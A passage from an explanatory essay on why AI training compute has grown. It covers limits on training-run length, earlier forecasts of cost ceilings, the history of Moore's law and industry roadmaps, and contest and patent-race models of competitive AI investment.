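Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth, and they are the factor most likely to run out soon. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the most compute by a certain deadline. If it buys chips early, they have longer to run. If it waits, it gets better chips for the same money. When performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts L years before the deadline delivers compute in proportion to

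L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Their estimate of g for hardware was 0.28, which gives a best length of about 3.6 years.

Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because a developer more or less fixes its training method at the start. Adding their estimate for algorithms, 0.54, shortens the best run to 1.2 years. If the budget is also growing, waiting gives the developer more money to spend, and the best length falls to 6.5 months. It rises to about 10 months if the developer can add new chips during the run.

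Epoch AI later updated the hardware and algorithm estimates and now assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which gives a run-length limit of 8.6 months. Among the largest language models, run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead assumes a limit of one year, which training runs would reach around March 2029. The difference is largely due to how fast algorithms improve. The formula gives a limit of about 12 months if they improve twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and less than six months if they improve sixfold, the high end.

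The theory has only partial support. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* found that the lengths of past runs were compatible with all but the shortest of the proposed limits, but judged two of the model's assumptions to be false. The paper still predicts that a limit of about a year will roughly hold as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

If runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI estimates that growth would fall from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3). To compensate, developers would have to increase the number of chips in a run about 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. This would be harder to finance than longer runs, because developers can run existing chips for another month without buying more. GPT-4's training run used up $40 million of value, but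 someone first had to pay for $800 million of hardware.

Competition could both increase and reduce training compute. It may push a developer to use more chips, but Epoch AI also expects competitive product cycles to encourage shorter runs, since a company that trains for a year has no new model to sell in the meantime.

### A budget decision, for whatever reason

If developers had kept their spending per run constant while chips improved by 49% a year, training compute would have grown about sevenfold in five years. At fivefold a year, it grows about 3,000-fold in the same period. Nearly all of the difference comes from decisions to spend more, so Moore's law alone cannot explain the compute trend.

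The split does not show whether developers made those decisions because of rivals, expected revenue or habit, since any of these could produce the same 76%.

Spending also depends on how chips improve. If chips had stopped improving, developers might have spent less because each training run would have been worse value for money, or more to reach the compute they wanted anyway. The 24% credited to chips therefore doesn't measure how much growth would have fallen without better chips.

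In a summary of their cost study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier and colleagues warn that developers will struggle to raise enough capital unless investors believe the economic returns justify the expense. A developer that wants a larger training run only to keep up with a rival may still have to persuade investors that the run will earn enough to justify its cost.

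## Did forecasts that rising costs would end the growth come true?

Growth that depends on rising spending has to slow when developers can't afford to spend more or no longer want to. Since 2018, several researchers have tried to predict when that would happen. They correctly expected the tenfold annual growth of the 2010s to end, but were less successful at predicting what would follow.

### Carey's spending ceilings

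About two months after OpenAI published its 2018 chart, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for such growth. He reasoned as follows:

1. The compute used in the largest project was growing about tenfold a year, while computing became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest project was therefore growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
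2. The largest project so far, AlphaGo Zero, had probably cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments.
3. A company could spend at most about $20 billion on one project, roughly the entire annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google. The US government could spend perhaps $200 billion, or 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.
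4. Going from $10 million to $20 billion would take 3.5 to 4.5 years, and going to $200 billion would take 5 to 6.

If specialised chips made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey's range was therefore 3.5 to 10 years, which put the end between early 2022 and 2028. For the trend to continue beyond that, the economy would have to grow tenfold a year. These were upper bounds, and he noted that the trend could stop sooner if AI research proved less economically useful. After the trend ended, growth in compute might return to the pace of Moore's law.

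Carey made a small error in the first step, multiplying by the time compute takes to grow tenfold (0.97 years) when he should have divided by it. Correcting this makes the dates in the last step three to six months earlier but doesn't change the argument.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years. Starting from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, the trend would have led to a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2023. The largest known run at that date, for GPT-4, used about 1/5,000 of that amount.

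Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended before costs reached the limits he predicted. Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, when the largest project cost about 1/2,000 of what he thought a company could afford.

### The replies

A forum post from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, updated Carey's calculation and estimated that companies could stay on the trend for about 2.5 more years. It suggested that the trend could end sooner if companies held their research budgets steady, because AI would then have to take money from other projects. It acknowledged in a footnote that this would be wrong if companies kept raising their total budgets, as Amazon and Google were doing at the time.

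The post also forecast a training run of around 10²⁵ FLOP within five years, even if growth slowed. That figure is a rough estimate of the computing a human brain does in 18 years. GPT-4 passed it four years after the post.

One commenter doubted that chip supply would limit growth. The commenter argued that if someone was willing to pay for a huge number of processors, manufacturers would build more factories, and experience might even lower the cost of each chip. Manufacturers did increase supply, as the growth in AI chip sales since 2023 shows.

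Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, drew a gloomier conclusion from OpenAI's chart than the many people who took it as a sign that very capable systems were close. He pointed out that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was also harder to sustain. He thought people should by default expect progress to slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level. In other fields, such as drug development, people usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign.

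The forum post's author replied that observers might instead have underestimated how capable the systems already were. Garfinkel was right that growth in compute would slow, but the slowdown did not lead to the disappointment he expected, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 both came after it.

### A training run that costs as much as the US economy produces

In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) again extrapolated OpenAI's trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months. They identified three limits: cost, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of training one model on many chips at once.

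The cost estimates use Google's cloud prices. By the end of 2021, the trend implied a run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing over $450 million. The table shows when a single run would match some famous expenses if the price of computing stayed the same.

| Expense | Amount | When one run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
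| Finding the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | about $26 trillion | June 2026 |

The last date follows from the doubling time. US GDP is about 58,000 times $450 million, which is just under 16 doublings, and at 3.4 months each, those take about four and a half years. Falling computing prices would delay the date only slightly, because each halving of the price offsets one doubling of compute, or 3.4 months of growth. The date would move to November 2026 if prices halved every four years, and to May 2027 if they halved every two years.

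Lohn and Musser forecast that chips would run out even earlier. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a single training run that kept to the trend would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years, or about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 3,000 times as much as Grok 4 used. The estimate of 35 million is probably much too high, as they acknowledged, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because even ten times as many chips would have postponed the date by only a year.

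The third limit is that the largest models no longer fit on one chip. A single copy of Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, took up 280 chips. The chips have to pass results to one another, and with enough of them this communication slows training. A commenter on the 2019 forum post had also raised this problem. Lohn and Musser thought it was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread the training of language models across many more chips. This limit turned out to be the weakest. Megatron-Turing used 4,480 chips in all, whereas Grok 4's training took the equivalent of about 100,000 faster ones.

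Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and correctly suspected that it already had. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date, and by the end of 2021 the trend was about 45 times higher than the largest known run. According to Epoch AI, the first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3 in February 2025, about three years after the trend would have reached that level. Cost can hardly explain why GPT-3 fell short, since Lohn and Musser thought it had probably cost only $4.6 million to train.

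Their forecast of what would come next was less accurate. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and thought that progress would require "a partial re-orientation away from the dominant strategy" of using more of it, and towards better algorithms and specialised applications. They saw a hint of this in the long wait for GPT-4, during which OpenAI was adapting GPT-3 for products such as the programming tool Codex. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months after the forecast, with over 60 times GPT-3's training compute. From the end of 2021 to July 2025, the record for training compute rose 250-fold.

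Lohn returned to the subject in *Scaling AI* (2023) and found that a line with a kink fitted the largest models far better than a straight one. He thought diminishing returns were the likely cause. From OpenAI's published results, he estimated that a $10 million model would write a working program for certain test problems 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, and a trillion-dollar model 91%. He noted that the time between GPT releases had roughly doubled with each new model, reaching about 1,000 days before GPT-4, and concluded that companies seemed more reluctant to increase their spending.

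The reluctance did not last. OpenAI released a larger model, GPT-4.5, about 700 days after GPT-4, and the overall record for training compute rose tenfold between December 2023 and July 2025. Lohn's curve may still be correct, because it shows only how much better a more expensive model would be at one task. A company also has to judge what the improvement is worth, and Lohn allowed that small improvements might be very valuable.

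### Forecasts based on slower growth

In 2022 Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation using the six-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues had found, which is equivalent to fourfold growth a year. Slower growth leaves more time before costs become prohibitive. Assuming Carey's figures and slow progress in hardware, costs take about eight years to rise from $10 million to $200 billion if compute grows fourfold a year, compared with about five years if it grows tenfold.

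Epoch AI considered three scenarios for how long fast growth would last before returning to the pace of Moore's law, and weighted them by judgement.

| Scenario | Time for computing to become ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | about 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | about 7 years | about 3 | about 12 years | 20% |
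| Bullish | 4 years | about 6 | about 18 years | 5% |

Even the bearish scenario puts the return to Moore's law around 2030, so its main claim is still untested. The projection also put the largest run in 2025 at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. The record was within that range at the start of the year, at 5 × 10²⁵, but by July it was more than three times the upper end. The projection was therefore too low, even though it allowed for a slowdown. Epoch AI had described these figures as projections of past trends, not as its best guess.

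A forecast of cost was more accurate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gave a best guess of $380 million for the most expensive training run in 2025, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Poleg found that the record cost had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which would put it at about $400 million if GPT-4 cost $40 million.

In that forecast, costs would grow only about 1.6-fold a year from 2025 and reach 1% of US GDP in 2040. If the past trend continued, they would reach that level in 2032. The expected slowdown was based partly on the author's intuition, and it is too early to say whether it has begun.

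### Where the forecasts went wrong

The next table projects growth at different rates from GPT-3 in May 2020 to July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4.

| Growth per year | Predicted largest run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold (recent growth in chip performance per dollar) | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 200 times too low |
| Fourfold (doubling every six months) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 20% too low |
| Tenfold (roughly OpenAI's 2018 trend) | 5 × 10²⁸ | 90 times too high |

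The projection in the middle row was accurate partly because of its starting point. Fourfold annual growth from Minerva, the largest run of 2022, gives only about a third of Grok 4's compute. Still, extrapolating the 2022 rate would have worked far better than assuming developers would hold their spending constant.

That gives some support to the view that the growth is a stable law, but the same approach failed badly in 2018, when OpenAI's trend probably looked at least as regular as the later one. A fitted line doesn't show whether its rate will continue for the next few years. A calculation of what developers can afford doesn't settle this either, because it only gives a date by which growth must have slowed, and the 2018 slowdown came long before any such date.

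The sceptics' arithmetic was broadly sound, and their weakest assumptions were about how much developers would be willing to spend. Carey treated the research budgets of the largest technology companies as a ceiling. Anthropic, which did not exist when he wrote, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. The figure covers all of the company's computing, and no known training run has cost close to $20 billion, so Carey's ceiling for a single project remains untested. But budgets of this size make such a project far easier to imagine than it was in 2018.

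The race reading can accommodate these errors easily, but so can the returns reading, since higher expected revenue would have upset the same assumptions.

The argument about affordability also still applies, but the projected dates are later. Fortune (2024) reported that Lennart Heim, who had worked with Sevilla on the 2022 study, warned in 2023 that training one frontier model could in theory cost more than US GDP. At Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5-fold annual growth, costs starting from GPT-4's $40 million would reach that level in about 2034, eight years later than on the trend Lohn and Musser examined.

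## Is Moore's law a law, or was it also made by competition?

The view that AI training compute grows by a stable law rests on a comparison with Moore's law. This comparison is evidence against an arms race only if Moore's law was not the product of a race too. Most historians and economists who have studied the question think competition did a good deal to keep Moore's law going.

### What Moore predicted

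In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Packaging made up most of a chip's cost, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. But bigger circuits were more likely to contain a defect, and beyond a certain size the cost of scrapped chips outweighed the saving. The number of components that made each one cheapest was about 10 in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that this number had roughly doubled every year since 1959 and expected it to keep doing so until 1975, when it would reach 65,000.

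This was a forecast about manufacturing cost. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, points out that Moore expected manufacturers to meet it with existing techniques, by making much larger chips.

In 1975 Moore calculated how the number of components on a chip had grown about 64,000-fold. Chips had become 20 times larger, finer features had packed components 32 times more densely, and clever design accounted for the remaining factor of about 100. He thought clever design could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

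The popular version, a doubling every 18 months, appears in neither paper. Flamm links it to dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard memory chip, whose capacity typically quadrupled every three years.

| Version | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | 1 year | 1,024× |
| Popular version | 18 months | about 100× |
| Moore, 1975 | 2 years | 32× |

Forecasts differ greatly depending on which version of Moore's law is used. The 1965 rate, annual doubling from a single component in 1959, gives 67 million components by 1985. The newest memory chips then held about a million bits, or about two million components, so that forecast would have been about 30 times too high. Doubling every two years from 65,000 components in 1975 gives 2.1 million, which is almost exactly right. Moore's law therefore needed a new growth rate after its first decade, much as the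 compute trend did after 2018.

### Did chips follow the law?

Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that chips never followed Moore's law. He says Moore's forecast for 1975 seemed correct partly because Moore treated a 16,384-bit memory chip as if it had 64,000 components. Intel soon stopped making that chip. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family came out, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The number then jumped as Intel put more memory on the processor chip.

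Tuomi's figures rule out the 18-month version, which would have put about 1.5 billion transistors on Intel's leading processor in 2000 instead of the actual 42 million. They fit Moore's 1975 version much better. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, so the count doubled about every 24 or 25 months on average over those 29 years. The law described the whole period very well, though it was a poor guide to any particular few years. Training compute has similarly grown at a fairly steady average rate, but very unevenly from year to year.

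Tuomi also complains that people keep rewriting what Moore said, and they still do. For example, the economics blog Conversable Economist calls the law "almost eerily accurate" and dates the two-year version to 1965.

### How rivalry kept the pace steady

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, argues that a technological trend persists partly because engineers believe it will. His main example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast these machines would improve, for example by a factor of ten every five years. Designers used such estimates to decide how fast their next machine had to be to compete. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he had aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. He learned that the chips would probably be about four times faster, so he used several processors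 at once to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

The shared estimate also limited what designers attempted. A more ambitious machine was more likely to fail and would cost more, and few supercomputers sold for over $20 million. Once a design was fast enough to match the machines competitors would probably release, designers had little reason to take the extra risk.

MacKenzie noted that almost nobody had studied what caused Moore's law. Flamm later suggested that a similar process had operated in the chip industry until the 1980s. He thinks companies kept to the Moore's law timetable because they believed all their competitors would. If its competitors had been slower, each company would probably have earned more on a different schedule. If he is right, this was an arms race in the strict sense. Flamm offers this as a possible interpretation, and he infers the companies' motives from their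 behaviour.

The memory chip market gives some idea of how the pressure worked. Japanese companies entered it in the late 1970s, while their government was helping to fund a joint research programme. Most American manufacturers tried new methods for the 64-kilobit generation that would also prepare them for the next one, and ran into delays. The Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Costs fell quickly as output rose, so latecomers had to match low prices while their own costs were still high. By 1983 Japanese companies had about three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

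A company could lose this contest by being slow or by attempting too much at once, which may be why the race settled into a regular pace instead of continually speeding up. Foreign competition also made that pace harder to disrupt. When a few American companies supplied nearly everyone, their delays could postpone a whole generation of chips. After Japanese companies entered the market, another supplier was usually ready to sell on time.

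Some writers put less weight on competition. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, has argued that Moore's law is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, and that people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. On his website, The Technium, he describes a trend curve that correctly pointed to a Moon landing about 30 years earlier than even enthusiasts expected. The example fits his argument poorly, because the United States and the Soviet Union were racing each other into space at the time, and the landings ended in 1972, after the United States had won.

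In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody contrasts Kelly's view with that of another historian, David Brock, who compares Moore's law to an act of Congress. In Brock's account, the industry's leading institutions in effect agreed to maintain it because a common target helped them coordinate. Mody thinks it is closer to the laws of supply and demand, which people create by their collective behaviour but experience as imposed on them. Even the heads of chip companies are largely locked in, he writes, "because they believe their collaborators and competitors are locked in".

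Shared expectations can decide how hard companies try, but materials still limit which devices work. Moore's 1975 forecast relied on a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, which was expected to keep components doubling every year for a few more years. These chips turned out to be too sensitive to natural background radiation, and growth slowed sooner than he had predicted.

### Roadmaps

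Competition alone could not keep chip makers on schedule. Each new generation of chips needs new machines and materials from many suppliers, who have to start work years ahead and finish at about the same time. In the 1990s the industry began to write the schedule down.

The American effort grew out of SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chip makers partly funded by the Department of Defense. In 1992 the industry published its first national roadmap, with target dates for each "node", or generation of manufacturing equipment. Each node reduced the width of features by about 30%, which roughly halves the area of a component (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Companies and suppliers used the roadmap to work out which technologies they would need and which problems could delay the rest of the work.

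Flamm's history suggests that the roadmaps influenced the pace without controlling it. The 1994 edition kept the traditional three years between nodes, but manufacturers introduced the next node a year early. The 1997 edition then adopted a two-year interval. The 1999 roadmap called for a return to a longer cycle, but manufacturers again introduced the next node after two years. Korean and Taiwanese companies were becoming serious competitors during this period. Flamm doubts that anyone can separate the effect of coordination from the effect of announcing a faster pace, which may have sped up suppliers by convincing them that the industry was about to speed up.

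Cooperation on a roadmap could also help one competitor more than the others. Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore designed his law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating other companies. Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the necessary equipment and materials, so Moore and his colleagues promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps. In Lécuyer's view, this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Moore described the law more mildly. In a remark quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, he said he grew comfortable with the term as the law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry".

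### The rising price of staying in

Each new generation of chips has needed a more expensive factory. Rock's law, which Moore attributed to the Intel board member Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

Factory costs have risen more slowly. According to the WTO's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?*, a leading-edge factory cost about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s. Doubling every four years would have brought the cost to around $170 billion. A hundredfold rise in about 40 years is closer to one doubling every six years, or 12% a year. Tuomi's figure of $2 billion for a new Intel factory in 2002 fits this slower rate.

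That was still enough to force out most competitors. The Hoover Institution reported in 2023 that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make the most advanced logic chips (below 10 nanometres) on a commercial scale. Two other large manufacturers, UMC and GlobalFoundries, had chosen not to compete at that level. The trade publication SemiWiki also lists a Japanese newcomer, Rapidus, at the 2-nanometre node, but says it is years behind TSMC in mass production.

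The survivors have to keep investing heavily. TSMC typically puts 30–50% of its revenue into capital expenditure. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes this investment as risky because a company must decide how much capacity to build for markets that may not exist yet, and a wrong guess leaves it with an expensive, idle factory. TSMC reduces that risk by making chips for many designers, so one customer's weak year need not leave the factory empty.

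The industry kept to its timetable at first, even as it lost competitors. It went from the 130-nanometre node in 2001 to the 3-nanometre node in early 2023. At a 30% reduction per step, that is between ten and eleven steps, or about one every two years. But node names stopped matching any measured dimension of the chip some time ago, so they are better evidence of how firmly the industry held to its schedule than of how much the chips improved.

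### A race can produce a steady trend

If Flamm and MacKenzie are right, Moore's law held for decades partly because companies were racing. Training compute could likewise grow steadily partly because developers are racing, so its steady growth is not evidence against a race. Nor should forecasters stop extrapolating the trend just because they find evidence of one.

Competition among chip makers produced a steady pace because they had a shared target, suppliers working to the same timetable, a growing market, and physical room for smaller components. The pace could change if any of these failed, even if the companies competed as hard as ever.

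The market for chips nearly failed several times. According to Tuomi, manufacturers fell behind Moore's curve between 1965 and 1968 because they could not think of enough products that needed such complicated chips. Calculators and computer memory then supplied the demand. In the slump of 1984 and 1985, Intel gave up making DRAM because it would have had to spend $400 million on factories with no obvious prospect of a profit. The personal computer revived demand, and the internet did so again in the 1990s. In Tuomi's account, chip technology mostly advanced with little regard to what users needed, and the industry could keep selling its chips because inventions made elsewhere kept creating new uses for them. His history suggests that the race could not have sustained itself, because companies had no reason to compete without a market for their chips.

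### Which of these supports exist for training compute?

AI has no equivalent of the three-year memory chip cycle. Lu argues that continued scaling needs repeated doublings of efficiency, much as chip making did, but acknowledges that the field has no single accepted pace. He cites one estimate that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019, and another that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, or halved about every three months. These estimates measure different things, and companies have not agreed to meet either one as a target.

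A target for training compute would also be difficult to enforce through competition. A memory chip's capacity was public, so every manufacturer knew what it had to match. Most leading developers now keep their training compute secret. They can see how well a competitor's model performs, but a model can improve through better methods as well as more compute. A race to build the best model therefore puts much weaker pressure on compute than the DRAM race put on the number of components.

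AI developers benefit from the regular arrival of new chips, so suppliers do have a timetable. But most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, and no published schedule sets how much more a developer spends each year.

Lu's model shows what would happen if spending stopped rising. He assumes a constant annual budget of power and hardware, and lets efficiency double β times a year. The reducible loss after t years, as a fraction of its starting value, is then

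X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))^(−κ)

Here κ is the exponent that relates loss to compute, which Lu sets at 0.063. With a flat budget, the reducible loss falls by about 25% in ten years if efficiency doubles every two years (β = 0.5), and by 14% if efficiency never improves. The exponent implied by the original Chinchilla constants is more than twice as large, about 0.15, and gives falls of 50% and 31%. With either exponent, efficiency makes a big difference when budgets are flat. But budgets have grown, and developers have so far relied more on spending than on the efficiency doublings that Lu considers essential. His analogy with Moore's law therefore fits efficiency gains better than it fits spending, which accounts for more of the growth in compute.

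Of the conditions that supported growth in chips, training compute most clearly shares a growing market. Chip makers, however, had a long time to find new customers. Tuomi remarks that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter", and the chip industry grew for three decades while remaining a small part of the economy. By Flamm's figures, semiconductor manufacturing rose from 0.09% of US GDP in 1965 to 0.77% in 1997.

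Developers can spread a training run across many chips, and can keep adding chips for as long as they can buy and power them. Money is probably a tighter limit than physical room. The cost of a leading chip factory took about 40 years to rise a hundredfold, and most manufacturers dropped out along the way. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold a year, a rate at which it rises a hundredfold in less than four years.

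## How can competition push developers to buy more compute than they otherwise would?

Economists have long studied contests in which companies spend money to beat one another, for example in advertising, lobbying and research. Their models show how rivalry can make companies spend more than they would without competitors. In most of these models the extra spending has a ceiling, which matters when explaining why training compute has grown for over a decade.

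### A contest for one prize

Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, such as the future profits of the leading AI company. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x

The firm keeps adding money until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar. This happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. Since the firms are equal, Y is (n − 1)x, and each firm spends

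x = (n − 1)V/n²

Total spending is n times this, or (n − 1)V/n. The table applies the formulas to a prize of $100 billion.

| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion | $4 billion |

A firm without rivals could win the prize by spending almost nothing, so competition causes almost all of this spending. If two firms each spent $1 billion, they would still have an even chance of winning, and each firm's expected profit would be $49 billion instead of $25 billion. But if one firm spends $1 billion, the other can raise its expected profit to $81 billion by spending $9 billion.

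The first firm would then want to spend $21 billion, the second would respond with $24.8 billion, and both would settle at $25 billion. If each step took a year, the largest budget would grow ninefold, then 2.3-fold, then by 18%, then by less than 1%. While it lasts, this escalation is an arms race in the strict sense, because each increase provokes another. Once both firms spend $25 billion, a slightly larger budget at one gives the other no reason to respond. If one firm spent $64 billion, the other would do best to cut its spending to $16 billion. With five firms, each would cut its spending by about 38 cents if its rivals together spent an extra dollar.

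### Why a contest needs a growing prize

The contest therefore sets a level of spending, which rises every year only if something else changes. For example, firms may expect a larger prize each year. Spending in the model is proportional to the prize, V, so if training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the expected prize would have to grow at the same rate, or more than 500-fold over five years.

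Korinek and Vipra noted in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that, if the optimists are right about AI's effect on economic growth, the rewards may be "astronomic", and it makes sense for companies to race to become the incumbent. They also described a camp that doubts the benefits will be so large.

The returns reading also relies on a larger expected prize. In the contest, though, a larger prize raises spending only if firms have rivals. When the expected prize grows by a dollar, two firms raise their combined spending by 50 cents, and five firms raise theirs by 80 cents.

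Easier finance can also make spending grow for a while. If two firms each want to spend $25 billion but can raise only $5 billion, their budgets can grow fivefold as investors become more willing to fund them, even if the prize stays the same. At 3.5-fold growth a year, that would take about 15 months. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, says AI companies will need to rely less on cash from their operations and more on debt, and that the role of private credit is growing rapidly. More borrowing can bring companies closer to the amount they want to spend, but it does not by itself make them want to spend more, unless someone else bears part of the risk.

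New entrants have a smaller effect. In this model, going from two firms of equal size to five raises total spending by 60%, and the total cannot exceed V however many more enter. Each firm's budget, and therefore the largest budget, falls from $25 billion to $16 billion. This matters because the compute trend depends more on the budgets of individual companies than on the industry's total.

### Being first and being better

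The basic contest model ignores timing. In patent-race models, firms seek the same discovery, the first to find it takes the prize, and spending more brings the discovery forward. The effect of adding rivals depends on how firms pay. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm invests once, at the start. With more rivals, each firm invests less, but the industry as a whole invests more and makes the discovery sooner. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde showed in 1980 that if firms instead pay as they go and stop when one of them wins, each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

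AI developers spend in both ways. Building a data centre resembles Loury's upfront investment, while renting chips month to month for research is closer to Lee and Wilde's ongoing spending. The comparison is imperfect because a patent ends the race for an invention, whereas a developer that releases the best AI model soon has to defend its lead against the next release.

A leading company also has a reason to spend early to keep competitors out. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 billion, and a competitor's entry would leave each firm with $30 billion. The competitor would pay up to $30 billion to enter, but the monopolist would pay up to $70 billion, the amount it stands to lose, to prevent that. The monopolist may therefore buy something it has no use for, just to keep the other firm from having it.

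Early spending on compute works as a competitive strategy only if it keeps rivals out. A developer can reserve chips or electricity that are in short supply, though it cannot patent the use of large amounts of compute. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) warns that shortages may lead companies to over-invest by signing long contracts for future capacity, which leaves them more exposed if demand is lower than expected. A company may sign such contracts because it fears that competitors will reserve the capacity first, even if it has no wish to hurt them.

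John Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs comes closer to explaining why individual budgets keep growing. These are costs that a company chooses the size of and can't recover, such as the cost of training a model. A training run costs the same however many people use the model, but a better model brings in more revenue in a larger market. If an improvement makes each customer willing to pay an extra dollar a month, it brings in $10 million a month from ten million customers and $1 billion from a billion.

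Sutton argued that when such a market grows, the leading companies spend more on quality instead of leaving room for many new competitors. His argument fits a compute trend in which the largest budgets rise while only a few companies stay at the frontier. But it applies only if the extra compute produces improvements that customers notice and will pay for.

### When the contest is a prisoner's dilemma

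Commentators often describe AI investment as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back, whatever the others do. That last condition is hard to meet. The table shows a firm's expected profit, in billions of dollars, in the two-firm contest for $100 billion.

| The firm's spending | Profit if the rival spends $10 billion | Profit if the rival spends $25 billion |
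|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 40 | 19 |
| $25 billion | 46 | 25 |
| $60 billion | 26 | 11 |

If the firms can choose only between spending $10 billion and $25 billion, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by spending $25 billion, whichever amount its rival chooses, yet both would earn more if both spent $10 billion than if both spent $25 billion. The dilemma does not extend to $60 billion, because spending that much is worse for a firm than spending $25 billion, whatever its rival does.

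In *The AI Investment Cycle*, Goswami (2026) calls heavy investment the "dominant choice" for any large firm and describes the result as a strategic trap. A prisoner's dilemma requires a dominant choice, but heavy investment can be dominant only up to some level of spending, and it isn't dominant if a firm's best choice depends on what its rivals do. For example, a developer might hold back if it could be sure that the others would too. Or the market might have room for only one very expensive model, so that a second developer would lose money by building another.

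These situations call for different remedies. Developers that would hold back if the others did mainly need a reliable way to check on one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would still gain by breaking the agreement, so someone would also have to enforce it. In a market with room for only one model, the race may end once a company has visibly committed itself and the others give up.

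### The BIS model of over-investment

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, applies contest theory to AI. In its model, firms compete for a few dominant positions, and a firm that invests more improves its own chances and lowers its rivals'. Each firm ignores the harm to its rivals, so the industry as a whole invests too much.

In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, firms can also commit early to gain a head start. To see the effect in a simpler case, suppose a data centre costs $20 billion and will bring in either $50 billion or $5 billion, with equal probability. If the company builds now, its expected profit is $7.5 billion. If it can wait until it knows how strong demand is, it builds only in the good case, and its expected profit doubles to $15 billion. A company without competitors would wait. But if a rival would capture the market in the meantime, waiting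 is worth nothing, so the company builds at once, and half the time it loses $15 billion. In the model, the rush to commit similarly makes a bust more likely.

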